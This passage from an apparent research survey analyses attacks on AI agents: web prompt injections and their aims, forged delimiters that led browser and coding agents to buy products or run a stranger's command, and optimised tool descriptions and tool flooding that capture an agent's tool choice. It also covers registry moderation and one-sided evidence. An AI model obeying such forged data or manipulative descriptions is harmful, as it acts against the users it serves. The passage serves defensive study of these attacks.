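Attackers on the open web have so far put in much less effort. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, and checked the matches. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million addresses. Two further sources brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. The table lists the aims of these injections, and one injection can have several.

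| Aim | Injections | Typical form |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | Tells the model to output random numbers or nonsense |
| Protect content | 4,093 | Forbids AI systems to reuse personal or copyrighted material |
| Identify AI bots | 3,096 | Tells any AI to include a telltale phrase in its reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Replaces the model's task for no evident purpose |
| Promote something | 1,521 | Demands praise, citations or a favourable review |
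| Steal data | 13 | Asks for secrets or the developer's instructions |

Only 13 of the injections resemble the passport theft. Site operators had placed about 80% of the injections in the main crawl, and the injections usually targeted programs that collect web content in bulk. Many of these operators probably see themselves as defending their sites. But a traveller's agent that reads such a page may still produce nonsense, so the text can harm a user the operator didn't mean to attack. The 1,521 promotional injections use instructions to influence a choice, so they are both prompt injection and poisoned selection.

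Khodayari and colleagues then tested 100 of the injections on 13 models asked to summarise the pages. Small models followed the injected order in 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text. Across all models, the rate was 3.9% for plain text and 1.1% for HTML. About 87% of the injections were invisible to human visitors, and HTML often shows that a passage is hidden, while conversion to plain text removes this clue. Some of the difference came from errors rather than resistance to the injections, because long HTML pages exceeded some models' limits.

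The search could find only injections that used known English phrases, so the count is a lower limit. Most of those phrases openly try to replace the model's task, which partly explains why 99% of the injections found do the same. The search would miss subtle injections and poisoned inputs that contain no instructions.

### Poisoned inputs that contain no order

An agent treats many details as reliable records, such as who sent an email or which button on a page has which number. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can forge these details within ordinary text.

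They divide what the agent reads into instructions I, trusted data D_T and untrusted data D_U. An email's sender field is trusted, because the mail service fills it in, while the body is untrusted, because anyone can write anything there. In both kinds of attack, the attacker adds text D_A to the untrusted part, written D_U ‖ D_A. With an injected order, the model responds almost as if the text had been among its instructions:

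LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I ‖ D_A, (D_T, D_U))

With *agent data injection*, it responds almost as if the text had been among the trusted data:

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T ‖ D_A, D_U))

The forgery exploits *delimiters*, the quotation marks, brackets and similar characters that separate one field or record from the next. Suppose the user asks the agent to send the passport details to whatever address the company's travel office has given. The thief sends an email whose body imitates the end of one message and the start of another from the travel office. The mail program correctly treats this as one email from a stranger, but the model may treat it as two. Even an inexact imitation can work. In one test on GPT-5.2, the standard forgery succeeded in 41.8% of cases, and one that used dollar signs instead of quotation marks succeeded in 38.8%.

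Choi and colleagues carried out three attacks on real products. The first targeted agents that operate a web browser. These agents number the elements of a page, and the model gives the number of the element to click. An attacker wrote a product review that imitated a "Read More" button but gave it the number of the real "Buy Now" button. An agent asked only to summarise the reviews then bought the product. The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser, but failed on ChatGPT Atlas, which gives elements random identifiers that an attacker can't easily predict.

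The other two attacks worked on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In one, a user asked the agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer had recommended. A stranger had posted a comment containing a forged second comment under a maintainer's name, and the agent ran the stranger's command. In the other, the description of a proposed code change contained a fake record of a tool call, which made it look as if the agent had already fetched the code and found it harmless. The agent accepted the change without examining the real code. The fake record closely resembles the forged reasoning in Ye and colleagues' experiments, where the model also judged the origin of text by its appearance.

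In a simulated office environment, data injection succeeded in 49.1% of 108 attacks on a GPT-5.2 agent without added defences, while injected orders succeeded in 0.2% of 935. The comparison exaggerates the difference because the orders came from an existing set of fixed attacks, of a kind that newer models have learned to resist. An attacker who adapted them would probably have done better. The results are still good evidence that resistance to familiar orders does not carry over to forged data.

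These attacks count as poisoned inputs because the harm comes from the content of the text the agent reads. The user wanted a summary of those particular reviews, so a fairer way of choosing pages or tools would not have helped. In the injection chain, P(obeyed | read) becomes the chance that the model accepts the forged data as genuine.

Checking whether each action was proper catches some of these attacks but not others. Buying a product is clearly wrong when the user asked for a summary. But running the maintainer's fix is exactly what the developer requested, and the only thing wrong is that someone else wrote it. The forged comment resembles the thief's booking tool in this way, because every step there was also proper except for the recipient.

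An attacker does not always need to forge a source. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) describes data that harms the user without containing an explicit instruction, and *SPA* (2026) gives the example of a payment that follows the user's plan but goes to a bank account the attacker chose. In *Oracle Poisoning* (2026), a database that agents consulted about a piece of software contained false entries meant to get past a security check. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the models that accepted the false data in all 30 trials. A careful human with no other source might have done the same. An agent that was better at recognizing who wrote a text would be better protected against the forged maintainer, but not against this attack, because the false entries did come from the database it was supposed to consult.

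Forged data can also influence a choice. Choi and colleagues point out that an attacker could fabricate price comparisons or reviews to make a shopping agent buy an overpriced product. That would be poisoned selection, because the user did ask for a purchase.

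## Attacks that win the choice among tools the agent can see

Agents choose tools by their descriptions, which nobody verifies, so a publisher can get its tool called more often by changing only the description. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures the increase.

They took 258 requests from a public test of function calling, each with one tool that could answer it, and gave the model two copies of that tool, one with the original description and one with an edited description. Every pair appeared in both orders. The table shows how many correct calls the edited copy received for each correct call to the original, so a value of 1 means the edit had no effect.

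| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to be the most effective tool for the purpose | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Says that the model should call it whenever possible | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Both of these in one sentence | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Claims active maintenance | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Says that OpenAI trusts it | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Says that over 100,000 users trust it | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Adds an example of use | 1.1 | 1.6 |
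| Combines several edits, including all of the above | 12.2 | 11.2 |

The edit in the first row makes a claim, and the one in the second is close to an order. The claim increased usage more on both models, so a defence that removed only the order would still leave the edited tool with more than three times the usage of its unedited twin. The edits did not make the agent work better or worse. GPT-4.1 made a correct call on 80.6% of requests with the combined edit and 81.0% with two identical descriptions.

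Faghih and colleagues extended the comparison to ten models. The sentence that joins the claim to the order won 81.8% of requests on average, against 7.3% for the original. On o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers, the original received no correct calls. The bare statement that OpenAI trusts the tool also worked on o4-mini, winning by 76.0% to 8.8%, but it had little effect on most of the other models. Faghih and colleagues suspect that reasoning amplifies such preferences, but they did not test this. Adding more claims did not always help, since the combined edit beat the original on o4-mini by only 45.4% to 37.8%.

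### Preferences that nobody planted

Models also favour some tools when nobody has edited anything. When Faghih and colleagues gave models two copies of a tool with identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 correctly called the first in the list on 80.2% of requests and the second on 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B never correctly called the second. The names may explain part of this, because one copy had a 1 added to its name and the other a 2. When Sneh and colleagues controlled for order in a similar test, Qwen2.5-7B still picked the tool numbered 1 in 72.6% of cases.

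Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, measured such preferences in seven models, using ten tasks with five interchangeable tools each. They put every request to the model five times and rotated the list so that each tool came first once. If P_i is the share of choices that goes to tool i, and K is the number of tools, the bias is

δ = ½ Σ |P_i − 1/K|

δ is the share of choices that would have to move to make the split even. If one tool took 57% of requests and the other four shared the rest equally, δ would be 0.37. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest δ of the seven models, at 0.37, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had the lowest, at 0.25. The same measure for position in the list ranged from 0.17 for Qwen3 235B to 0.50 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Position tended to matter most in tasks where no single tool stood out.

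A platform can remove the effect of position by shuffling the list. If it lists tools in order of retrieval score, a closely matching description helps a tool twice, by getting it into the list and by placing it near the top. Shi and colleagues saw a hint of this. One retriever always returned their tool but ranked it lower than the other retrievers did, and the attack succeeded in 95% of cases instead of 100%.

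In Blankenstein and colleagues' data, the best predictor of a tool's selection rate was the similarity between its description and the request. Promotional wording had little consistent influence. This seems to contradict the table above, but Blankenstein and colleagues compared 50 existing descriptions, which differ in many ways at once and may rarely make strong promotional claims, whereas Faghih and colleagues added promotional wording and changed nothing else. The seven features that Blankenstein and colleagues measured together explained less than 40% of the variation in selection rate.

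Some of the remainder may come from training. Blankenstein and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens filled with one language-detection tool's metadata, and the tool's share rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. Models may therefore favour a service that many web pages describe. Most of the larger models also favoured the same tools, so wording an attacker has tuned on one model has a fair chance of working on another.

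### Advertising copy and attractive metadata

*MPMA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers a publisher who wants more calls to an MCP server because each call earns money. The experiments placed one manipulated server among five rivals with paraphrased descriptions, so an even choice would give it 16.7% of requests. They tested five models on eight kinds of service, such as weather and web search, with ten requests for each kind. When the server's description opened with a claim to be the best tool in the world, it won every request in almost all settings. Putting "best" into the tool's name usually had the same effect, but GPT-4o sometimes chose the renamed tool less often than chance.

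Since a reviewer would notice such a boast, Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite the descriptions in four advertising styles: authoritative, emotional, exaggerated and subliminal. A genetic algorithm then altered and recombined the drafts for five rounds, with GPT-4o keeping those that looked least suspicious. The search optimized only for stealth, not for whether agents picked the tool. Agents still chose the tools with these descriptions for 92% of requests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 79% on DeepSeek-V3, 74% on Qwen3-235B and 63% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 22% on GPT-4o. Language models acting as reviewers flagged at most 5% of the rewritten descriptions, compared with 10% of the originals.

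These averages are less precise than they look. The ten requests for each service were much alike, and many results were either 0% or 100%. On GPT-4o, for instance, the exaggerated style won all ten web-search requests and none of the requests for six of the other seven services. The effective sample is closer to eight services than to eighty requests. Wang and colleagues also estimate that the plain boast could divert about $248,000 a year in web search alone, but the largest item in their estimate is ten times too high. The inputs they list for it multiply to about $31,000, not the $310,250 they report.

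Their most surprising result involved eight servers that tell the time, six of them manipulated. DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini chose an honest server every time, and their explanations cited a preference for the most straightforward tool. Wang and colleagues suggest that so many boasts made the models more cautious. The test covered only one service, but the result fits the earlier argument about gaming.

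The Attractive Metadata Attack of Mo and colleagues searches for wording that agents actually pick. A language model writes a batch of tool documents. An agent then tries each one on sample requests, which gives its selection rate p. The search scores the document by

V = p + λ(p − p_parent)

where p_parent is the rate of the document it grew out of, and λ sets how much weight improvement receives. The best documents become the parents of the next batch. Words such as "comprehensive" and "insight" turned out to be attractive across many domains.

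The table shows how often agents called the malicious tool. In the "task known" columns, the attacker knew the agent's field and the tools it used. "One request" means that a language model wrote attractive metadata without any search.

| Model | Task known, one request | Task known, search | Task unknown, search | Task unknown, search plus an order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | 83.6% | 95.6% | 83.1% | 99.2% |
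| Llama-3.3 70B | 90.4% | 94.8% | 76.6% | 99.6% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 86.4% | 94.5% | 39.0% | 98.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72.4% | 81.4% | 23.1% | 97.2% |

Knowing the task mattered much more than searching, at least for the last two models. Searching added only 4 to 12 percentage points to what a single request to a language model achieved. The passport thief, who knows that travellers want flights, would get most of the benefit with almost no effort.

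These rates are not directly comparable with those of Wang and colleagues. Mo and colleagues' agents worked through several subtasks, and the attack counted as a success if the agent called the malicious tool, whether or not it displaced an honest one. When the attacker knew the task, the agents also completed between 86% and almost 100% of their tasks, so a user would usually have had no reason to complain.

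### Learning from selection rates

ToolTweak, the attack by Sneh and colleagues, treats the agent's choices as feedback, much as an online shop tests two versions of a page. With Q for a set of user requests and T for the competing tools, the attacker looks for the tool document t that the model E is most likely to pick across those requests:

max_t Σ_{q∈Q} P[E(q, T ∪ {t}) = t]

In each round, the attacker runs the requests through the agent and counts how often the agent picks the attacker's tool. An attacking language model then receives the competitors' documents, some sample requests, and every earlier version of its own tool with that version's selection rate, and writes a new name and description for the tool. After ten rounds, the attacker keeps the best version.

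Sneh and colleagues tested this on the ten tasks described earlier, each with five equivalent tools. In the main experiment, the same model was both attacker and victim. For comparison, they also tested the boastful fixed suffix mentioned earlier.

| Model | No attack | ToolTweak | Fixed suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 19.0% | 73.6% | 76.4% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9% | 50.7% | 89.5% |
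| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.9% | 48.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9% | 45.9% | 61.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 34.0% | 38.1% |

The fixed suffix beat ToolTweak on five of the six models, by almost 39 points on Grok 3 Mini. The comparison favours ToolTweak, because its figure is the best of ten rounds while the suffix gets a single try. The first round uses the original description, so ToolTweak can never score below its starting point. However, Sneh and colleagues told the attacking model to write claims that would survive rewording, and ToolTweak did hold up better when the agent paraphrased the descriptions first. An attacker who faces no such defence has little reason to run ToolTweak's loop on most of these models.

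Because tools start from very different rates, Sneh and colleagues also report a normalised improvement,

NI = (BSR − OSR) / (100 − OSR)

where OSR is the original selection rate and BSR the best rate that the attack reached, both in percent. The averages for DeepSeek give (81.6 − 20.2) / (100 − 20.2), or 77%, so the attack captured about three quarters of the requests that the average tool was not already winning. The measure can hide differences in damage. A flight tool that rises from 20% to 60% and one that rises from 70% to 85% both score 50%, but the first gains 40 bookings in every hundred and the second gains 15.

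The attack works less often when the attacker knows less, but it still works. On DeepSeek, hiding the competitors' documents lowered the success rate from about 82% to 73%, and showing two sample requests instead of ten lowered it to 74%. An attacker who saw neither documents nor requests, and learned only how often the agent picked the tool, still reached about 60%. It is doubtful that a platform would share its users' requests, but the attack depends on this less than it first appears. The attacker still needs usage figures for each revision, though most of the gain came from the first rewrite.

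Descriptions written by one model also worked on others, but the selection rate depended more on which model was choosing the tool than on which had written the description. DeepSeek picked the attacker's tool about 60% of the time whichever model had written its description, while Gemini and Llama agents mostly picked it between 20% and 40% of the time. In one run, Gemini, acting as the attacker, failed to raise a geocoding tool's selection rate above zero, then gave the tool a popular rival's name. The test software rejected the duplicate name, but MCP would allow it on a separate server.

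### Getting retrieved and then picked

In all of these experiments the model saw the attacker's tool. ToolHijacker, the attack by Shi and colleagues, also has to get past a retriever, and its attacker sees no part of the real system. The attacker rehearses on the replica mentioned earlier, which has invented requests q_1 to q_m, a stand-in catalogue T′, a stand-in retriever R′_k and a stand-in model E′. The aim is

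max_t (1/m) Σ_i 1[E′(q_i, R′_k(q_i; T′ ∪ {t})) = t]

where 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The sum counts the requests for which the replica both retrieves the attacker's tool and picks it.

Shi and colleagues split the tool description into two parts, R for retrieval and S for selection, and write them in turn. For R, a language model reads five invented requests and summarises the functions that would answer them. This summary is close to real requests in the embedding space because it describes the same need. For S, an attacking model drafts variants of a closing passage and tests each on the replica with all five requests. It keeps the ten most successful drafts and writes new variants of them until one is selected for every request or it reaches the round limit. A second version instead uses the gradients of open models to adjust individual tokens,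 and penalises unreadable text.

Shi and colleagues tested single planted tools in two catalogues, MetaTool with 199 honest tools and ToolBench with 9,650. Each catalogue had seven target tasks, with 100 phrasings per task. Across eight models, from Llama-2-7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first version of the attack succeeded in 83% to 100% of cases on MetaTool and 78% to 93% on ToolBench. The planted tool reached the retriever's top five for 95% of ToolBench requests. A description that just told the model to output the tool's name succeeded against GPT-4o in only 4% of MetaTool cases. The researchers attribute this low rate mainly to the retriever. It seldom returns descriptions unrelated to the task, so it incidentally filters out crude attacks.

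To find out what each part contributes, they ran one MetaTool task on GPT-4o with R alone, S alone and both. The last column is the share of requests for which the agent chose the tool, divided by the share for which the retriever returned it.

| Version and text used | Retrieved | Chosen | Chosen when retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model search, R alone | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Language-model search, S alone | 65% | 63% | 97% |
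| Language-model search, both | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Gradients, R alone | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradients, S alone | 99% | 16% | 16% |
| Gradients, both | 100% | 95% | 95% |

In the first version the two steps are almost independent. R gets the tool into the list, and S gets it chosen nearly every time it is there. The 5% rate for R alone is a useful baseline because it shows how often the tool would have been chosen with an accurate, plain description. Each MetaTool target had four or five honest tools that could do the job, so the attacker's tool started well below an even share, and almost all of its success came from S.

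In the gradient version, by contrast, S alone was retrieved almost every time, but GPT-4o picked it in only 16% of cases. Shi and colleagues had optimised S to follow R in a description, and it apparently works only in that position. A model may need to read what a tool does before text promoting that tool has much effect. The experiment covered one task and one model from 2024, so it can't show how general either pattern is, but it does show that a high retrieval rate doesn't reliably predict the final choice.

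The replica also has to resemble the real system in some respects. When the attacker rehearsed against only one competitor, the success rate fell by 16 percentage points for the first version and 50 for the gradient version as the real list grew from one tool to five. The invented requests mattered less. With only one, the first version still succeeded 92% of the time.

### Measurements on newer models

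Almost all of the models above date from 2025 or earlier. In *Spoofing the Toolbox*, Dai, Sun and Tao (2026) repeated several of the attacks on GPT-5 and on Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model from 2026, and added their own attack, TSA. TSA uses a model to rewrite an honest tool's description in repeated rounds. The model is shown which earlier drafts won and which lost, and is steered towards natural-sounding text. In the main tests, the agent chose from ten tools, and the attacker had practised only on Llama-3.3-70B.

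| Attack | Qwen3.8, TSABench | Qwen3.8, MetaTool | GPT-5, TSABench | GPT-5, MetaTool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSA | 75% | 75% | 92% | 90% |
| ToolHijacker | 72% | 62% | 81% | 89% |
| Attractive Metadata Attack | 74% | 51% | 67% | 64% |
| Tag marking the text as important | 29% | 62% | 43% | 77% |
| Advertising styles from MPMA | 25% | 34% | 36% | 51% |

These rates have a different baseline from the earlier ones. Most of the tests seem to have included only one honest tool that fitted the request, in which case an even choice would give the attacker about half. Against that baseline, the advertising styles gained nothing on either model, and the Attractive Metadata Attack had no clear effect on Qwen3.8 with MetaTool. TSA and ToolHijacker are still well above half. In a variant with three suitable honest tools, where an even share would be 25%, TSA won 76% of cases.

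GPT-5 was more vulnerable than the smaller Qwen3.8 to four of the five attacks on both sets of tools, and results for the fifth, the Attractive Metadata Attack, were mixed. Dai and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may react more strongly to prominent signals such as the tag, which matches Faghih and colleagues' suspicion about o4-mini. But Blankenstein and colleagues found less bias in larger models than in smaller ones, so the effect of scale is unsettled. Dai and colleagues did not test Gemini 4 Argon, which best resisted adaptive injection in the previous section, or any comparable model from late 2026.

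*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tests attacks that use *WebMCP* tools, which a web page offers directly to a browsing agent. The main attack through a tool's framing made three models call the malicious tool in 35%, 0% and 72% of trials. A variant with a more plausible name changed the rates to 55%, 50% and 12%. The second model was thus less vulnerable than the third to the main attack but more vulnerable to the variant. A model's resistance to one description is therefore poor evidence of how it will respond to another.

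### Whether this is prompt injection

Shi and colleagues call their attack prompt injection, while Mo and colleagues reject that label for theirs. Wang and colleagues agree with Shi and colleagues, because manipulative text enters the model's input through the tool document. The definition used here also requires the model to follow that text as an instruction.

The evidence is mixed on whether ToolHijacker's tool descriptions contain obvious commands. Shi and colleagues write that their documents "lack jarring or obvious instructions", and use this to explain why models trained to ignore injected orders still picked the tool. Dai and colleagues, who generated ToolHijacker descriptions themselves, report explicit commands to select the tool, some in capital letters. A detector built on a language model flagged 85% of those descriptions, and human readers ranked them among the most suspicious.

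Both accounts can be right. The search for S scores candidates only by how often the agent chooses the tool, so it may produce a command in one run and praise for the tool in another. One ToolHijacker description may therefore be prompt injection while another is not, even though the attacker has the same goal in both cases. The ablation cannot separate the effect of commands from that of persuasive claims because it removes all of S. Deleting only the commands and measuring again would show how much they contribute.

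In Mo and colleagues' results, metadata without an instruction already worked well when the attacker knew the task. When the attacker did not, adding an instruction raised success on GPT-4o-mini from 23% to 97%. An instruction therefore seems to help most when the tool fits the task poorly, but the passport thief's tool fits its task well.

Later attacks rely less on explicit commands. *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (2026) steers the choice among skills by coordinating a prompt meant for users with the skill's description, without any explicit instruction to select anything. TSA starts from ten drafts, eight of which contain a command, but its search favors natural wording. The detector that caught most of the ToolHijacker descriptions flagged none of TSA's, which readers found about as trustworthy as the benign originals.

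## Attacks on which tools and evidence the agent gets to see

Every attack in the previous section left honest tools on the model's list, so a more careful model could have picked one of them. An attacker who controls the list can keep honest tools off it. In the flight example, the retriever passes five tools to the model. If all five belong to the thief, the booking will go through the thief however carefully the model compares them.

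Jawad and Brunel call this state *top-k domination*. Their attack, ToolFlood, aims for it by publishing many tools at once. If T_M is the set of the attacker's tools, the number of places they hold on the list for request q is

D(q) = |R_k(q;T) ∩ T_M|

The attacker dominates the list when D(q) = k. The *domination rate* is the share of requests for which this happens.

### How ToolFlood fills the list

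The retriever ranks tools by their similarity to the request, s(q,t), so 1 − s(q,t) serves as a distance. Let a_k(q) be the distance from the request to the attacker's k-th closest tool, and b(q) the distance to the closest honest tool. Leaving ties aside,

D(q) = k if and only if a_k(q) < b(q)

For the Lisbon request, the thief needs five tools that all lie closer to the request than the best-matching honest one. The thief can't calculate b(q), because Jawad and Brunel assume an attacker who sees neither the honest tools nor the real retriever. ToolFlood therefore uses a fixed distance δ and an embedding model of the attacker's own. A tool *covers* a request if it lies within that distance:

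Cover(q,t) = 1 if 1 − s(q,t) ≤ δ, and 0 otherwise

The attacker has a sample Q of likely requests and can publish at most B tools. The aim is to cover each request r times, where r is normally set to k:

max Σ_{q∈Q} min{r, Σ_{t∈T_M} Cover(q,t)}, with |T_M| ≤ B

Because of the minimum, adding a sixth tool near a request that already has five does not help the attacker, so it is better to spread tools over the whole task.

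To find such tools, ToolFlood draws 20 sample requests at random and has a language model write names and one-sentence descriptions for ten tools that suit all 20. Repeating this 1,000 times produces 10,000 candidates. The attacker then repeatedly adds the candidate that covers the most requests still short of their quota, until every request has enough tools or the budget runs out. A description that suits 20 requests tends to lie near many of them in the embedding space, so one tool can cover many requests. The descriptions only need to state what the tool does, without boasts or instructions.

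Jawad and Brunel attacked ten tasks in each of two catalogues, one task at a time. They built each flood from 100 sample requests and tested it on 50 others. The table compares ToolFlood with random tools and with a simpler attack that writes one tool for each sample request and repeats that request in its description. An attack succeeds if the agent picks any of the attacker's tools. The ranges cover GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini.

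| Catalogue | Attack | Tools added | Domination rate | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench (11,759 tools) | Random tools | 200 | 0% | 0.2–1.0% |
| ToolBench | One tool per sample request | 100 | 82% | 90.9–92.0% |
| ToolBench | ToolFlood | 145 | 91% | 94.6–96.1% |
| MetaTool (199 tools) | Random tools | 200 | 1.6% | 3.8–4.6% |
| MetaTool | One tool per sample request | 100 | 95% | 98.1–98.3% |
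| MetaTool | ToolFlood | 171 | 97.2% | 99.0–99.6% |

How close the attacker's tools are to the targeted task matters far more than how many there are. Adding 200 random tools to MetaTool doubled the size of the catalogue, but they were selected for less than 5% of requests. Almost all of ToolBench's 11,759 honest tools serve other tasks, so the attacker only has to outnumber the few near the targeted one.

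The 145 tools, about 1.2% of the ToolBench catalogue, are the average for a single task, so a flood across all ten tasks might take more than a thousand. Other tests with about the same number of tools gave domination rates of 82% to 86%. Results for smaller floods vary more. In one test, 30 tools dominated the list for 84% of ToolBench requests, but in a breakdown by task with the same number of tools, the domination rate averaged only 41%, with 79% attack success.

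The attacker also has to guess some settings, such as how many tools the retriever returns. If the attacker plans for five and the retriever returns ten, the domination rate falls from 82% to 52%, although the agent still picks one of the attacker's tools 80% of the time. Planning for ten requires about twice as many tools. The choice of substitute embedding model matters less. With 30 tools and a small open model as the substitute, the attack succeeded 92% to 96% of the time against three other retrievers, including one trained specifically to find tools.

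### Why the choice of model hardly matters

Under domination, every tool on the retrieved list is the attacker's. If the model uses any tool from the list, P(chosen | retrieved) is therefore 1, however the descriptions are worded. Earlier attacks raised this probability through persuasive wording. ToolFlood's descriptions are about as plain as the retrieval half of ToolHijacker's, which was seldom enough on its own to get a tool picked, but ToolFlood leaves no legitimate tools on the list to compete with them.

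The attack success rate is therefore at least as high as the domination rate, as long as the model always picks a tool. It is usually higher, because the model sometimes picks an attacker's tool from a list that also includes legitimate tools. Across the three models tested, the success rate at a fixed budget differed by at most two percentage points.

A model can still refuse to use any of the tools. In a test with 100 planted tools, GPT-4o declined to call a tool in 7% of cases, up from 2% without the attack. Jawad and Brunel argue that this doesn't help the user, since the legitimate tools stay hidden and the task fails. That is true of the attack they tested, which only denied service because the planted tools did nothing. In the passport theft, however, a refusal protects the traveller, who gets no booking but keeps the passport number private. A model that refused more often would help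 there, and models newer than these three may well do so.

Searching again with different words is unlikely to help much. Six kinds of rewording, from shortening a request to making it more formal, changed the success rate by less than two points. An agent that can reach the service another way, such as through a booking tool the user installed earlier, would be in a better position.

Flooding also isn't always better than persuasion. Jawad and Brunel compared ToolFlood with the Attractive Metadata Attack and ToolTweak on MetaTool, giving each attack the same number of tools. With ten tools each, all three attacks got a tool picked for between 75% and 77% of requests on GPT-4o, but ToolFlood dominated the list for 76% of requests, compared with 45% and 28% for the others. An attacker who only wants to be picked might do as well with persuasive descriptions. Dominating the list is worth the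 extra effort mainly when persuasive descriptions don't work well on the model.

### Who can publish, and how much

ToolFlood requires a catalogue that lets one attacker publish dozens or hundreds of tools. Jawad and Brunel name the official MCP Registry, the GPT Store and three other public directories as targets, and leave vetted company catalogues out of scope.

The rules of the MCP Registry partly support this assumption. Publishers must prove that they control a GitHub account or web domain, and the registry ties each server's name to it. This shows where an entry came from but does little to limit the number of entries. The maintainers are considering stricter rate limits and automatic spam detection. Under the registry's *moderation policy*, users should assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers leave security scanning to others, but they remove malware, servers that don't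 work, and mass-created spam, such as the same server under several names. They keep servers that do the same thing as other servers.

The non-functional tools in Jawad and Brunel's experiments would break these rules and could be removed if anyone noticed them. If an attacker instead published many working flight-booking tools, those would be harder to remove because each would look like another competing service. Removal is also incomplete, since the registry marks an entry as deleted but normally leaves its description available to the directories that copy it.

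Those copies matter because agents are not supposed to use the registry directly. The registry mainly supplies marketplaces, which can add their own checks and ratings. A flood would have to get past any filtering the marketplace applies, and Jawad and Brunel did not test a live marketplace.

ClawHub, the public skill registry for OpenClaw, has stricter rules. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that can search the registry and choose skills itself. According to ClawHub's early documentation, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill, and the registry automatically hid a skill once more than three users had reported it. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* now forbids flooding search results with near-identical skills, publishing hundreds of listings with little use or upkeep, inflating downloads or stars, and rotating accounts to get around limits. It allows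 large collections if the listings are distinct, maintained and used by real people.

ToolFlood's tools are varied enough that a check for near-duplicates would miss many of them. The rule against hundreds of unused listings would fit better, but it might not catch a flood of 30. Enforcement also takes time. Under OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, the registry checks daily for signs of publisher abuse. A publisher above the threshold first gets a warning with a deadline, and may lose the account only if a scan after that deadline still finds a problem. Malware checks can also miss harmful skills. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May 2026, after it had added scanning. One had a file inflated beyond the scanners' size limits.

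Vetting publishers makes flooding harder, but it doesn't control where their descriptions land in the embedding space. Attackers can also steal a trusted identity. Jawad and Brunel cite a September 2025 attack on the software registry npm, in which a worm used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of more than 500 packages under the packages' real names. Jawad and Brunel also tested several defences for open catalogues, and limiting the number of tools per publisher helped most.

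### Showing only some of the evidence

Someone who runs the ranking system can mislead an agent without publishing anything. A travel site that earns commission from one airline could show the agent only favourable reviews of that airline, all of them genuine. The passport thief would have to take over a search engine or retriever to do this.

Usman tested this kind of influence with arguments about remote work. A language model, Gemma 4-e4b, wrote 100 short posts, none of which contained an instruction. There were 20 posts at each of five positions, from strongly favouring offices to strongly favouring remote work, and each group of 20 had five posts in each of four tones, from calm to inflammatory. This let Usman draw selections that favoured opposite sides but matched in strength and tone.

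The agent read 50 posts, five at a time, and then recommended a policy for a company. Usman scored a full return to the office as 0, a hybrid arrangement as 1 and remote-first work as 2. If Y_s(office) and Y_s(remote) are the scores after two mirrored selections in trial s, the agent's susceptibility over n trials is

Δ = (1/n) Σ_s [Y_s(office) − Y_s(remote)]

A negative value means that the agent moved towards the side the selection favoured, and zero means that the selection made no average difference.

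Llama 3.2-3B, a small open model, recommended remote-first work in all 50 trials with mostly pro-remote posts and in all 50 with a balanced set. When 40 of the 50 posts favoured offices and the other ten were neutral, it switched to the hybrid policy in 34 of 50 trials, so the remote-first rate changed by Δ = −34/50 = −0.68. Reordering the same 50 posts gave Δ = −0.06, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

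The order of the posts had no effect, although position strongly affected the choice among tools in the previous section. This may be because the agent there had to pick one of several near-equal options, while here it could weigh all the posts together. No experiment has compared the two settings directly.

Gemma 4-e4b chose the hybrid policy in all 300 trials. It also chose that policy all 50 times it was shown no posts, so the experiment can't show whether the model resists one-sided evidence in general or has a fixed answer to this question.

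Usman then tested seven open models on six related decisions, including hiring, office investment and promotion, to see whether a short test could predict the effect of a long one. Each model saw five one-sided documents in the short test and 45 different ones in the long test. On three models he had held back, the two results had a rank correlation of 0.855 across 18 combinations of model and decision. A rule that flagged any short-test effect of at least 0.2 caught nine of the 13 combinations that moved by at least that much in the long test, with no false alarms. A developer could use the short test to find vulnerable decisions quickly, but passing it would not show that an agent is safe.

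Warning the agent without supplying the missing evidence had little effect. In one condition, a note told the agent that an untrusted system had selected and ordered the documents, that they might overrepresent one viewpoint, and that they should not be used to judge how common each view was. The average effect across the seven models was about 0.6 without the note, and the note reduced it by 0.025, which is within chance. One model improved noticeably, three improved slightly and three got slightly worse.

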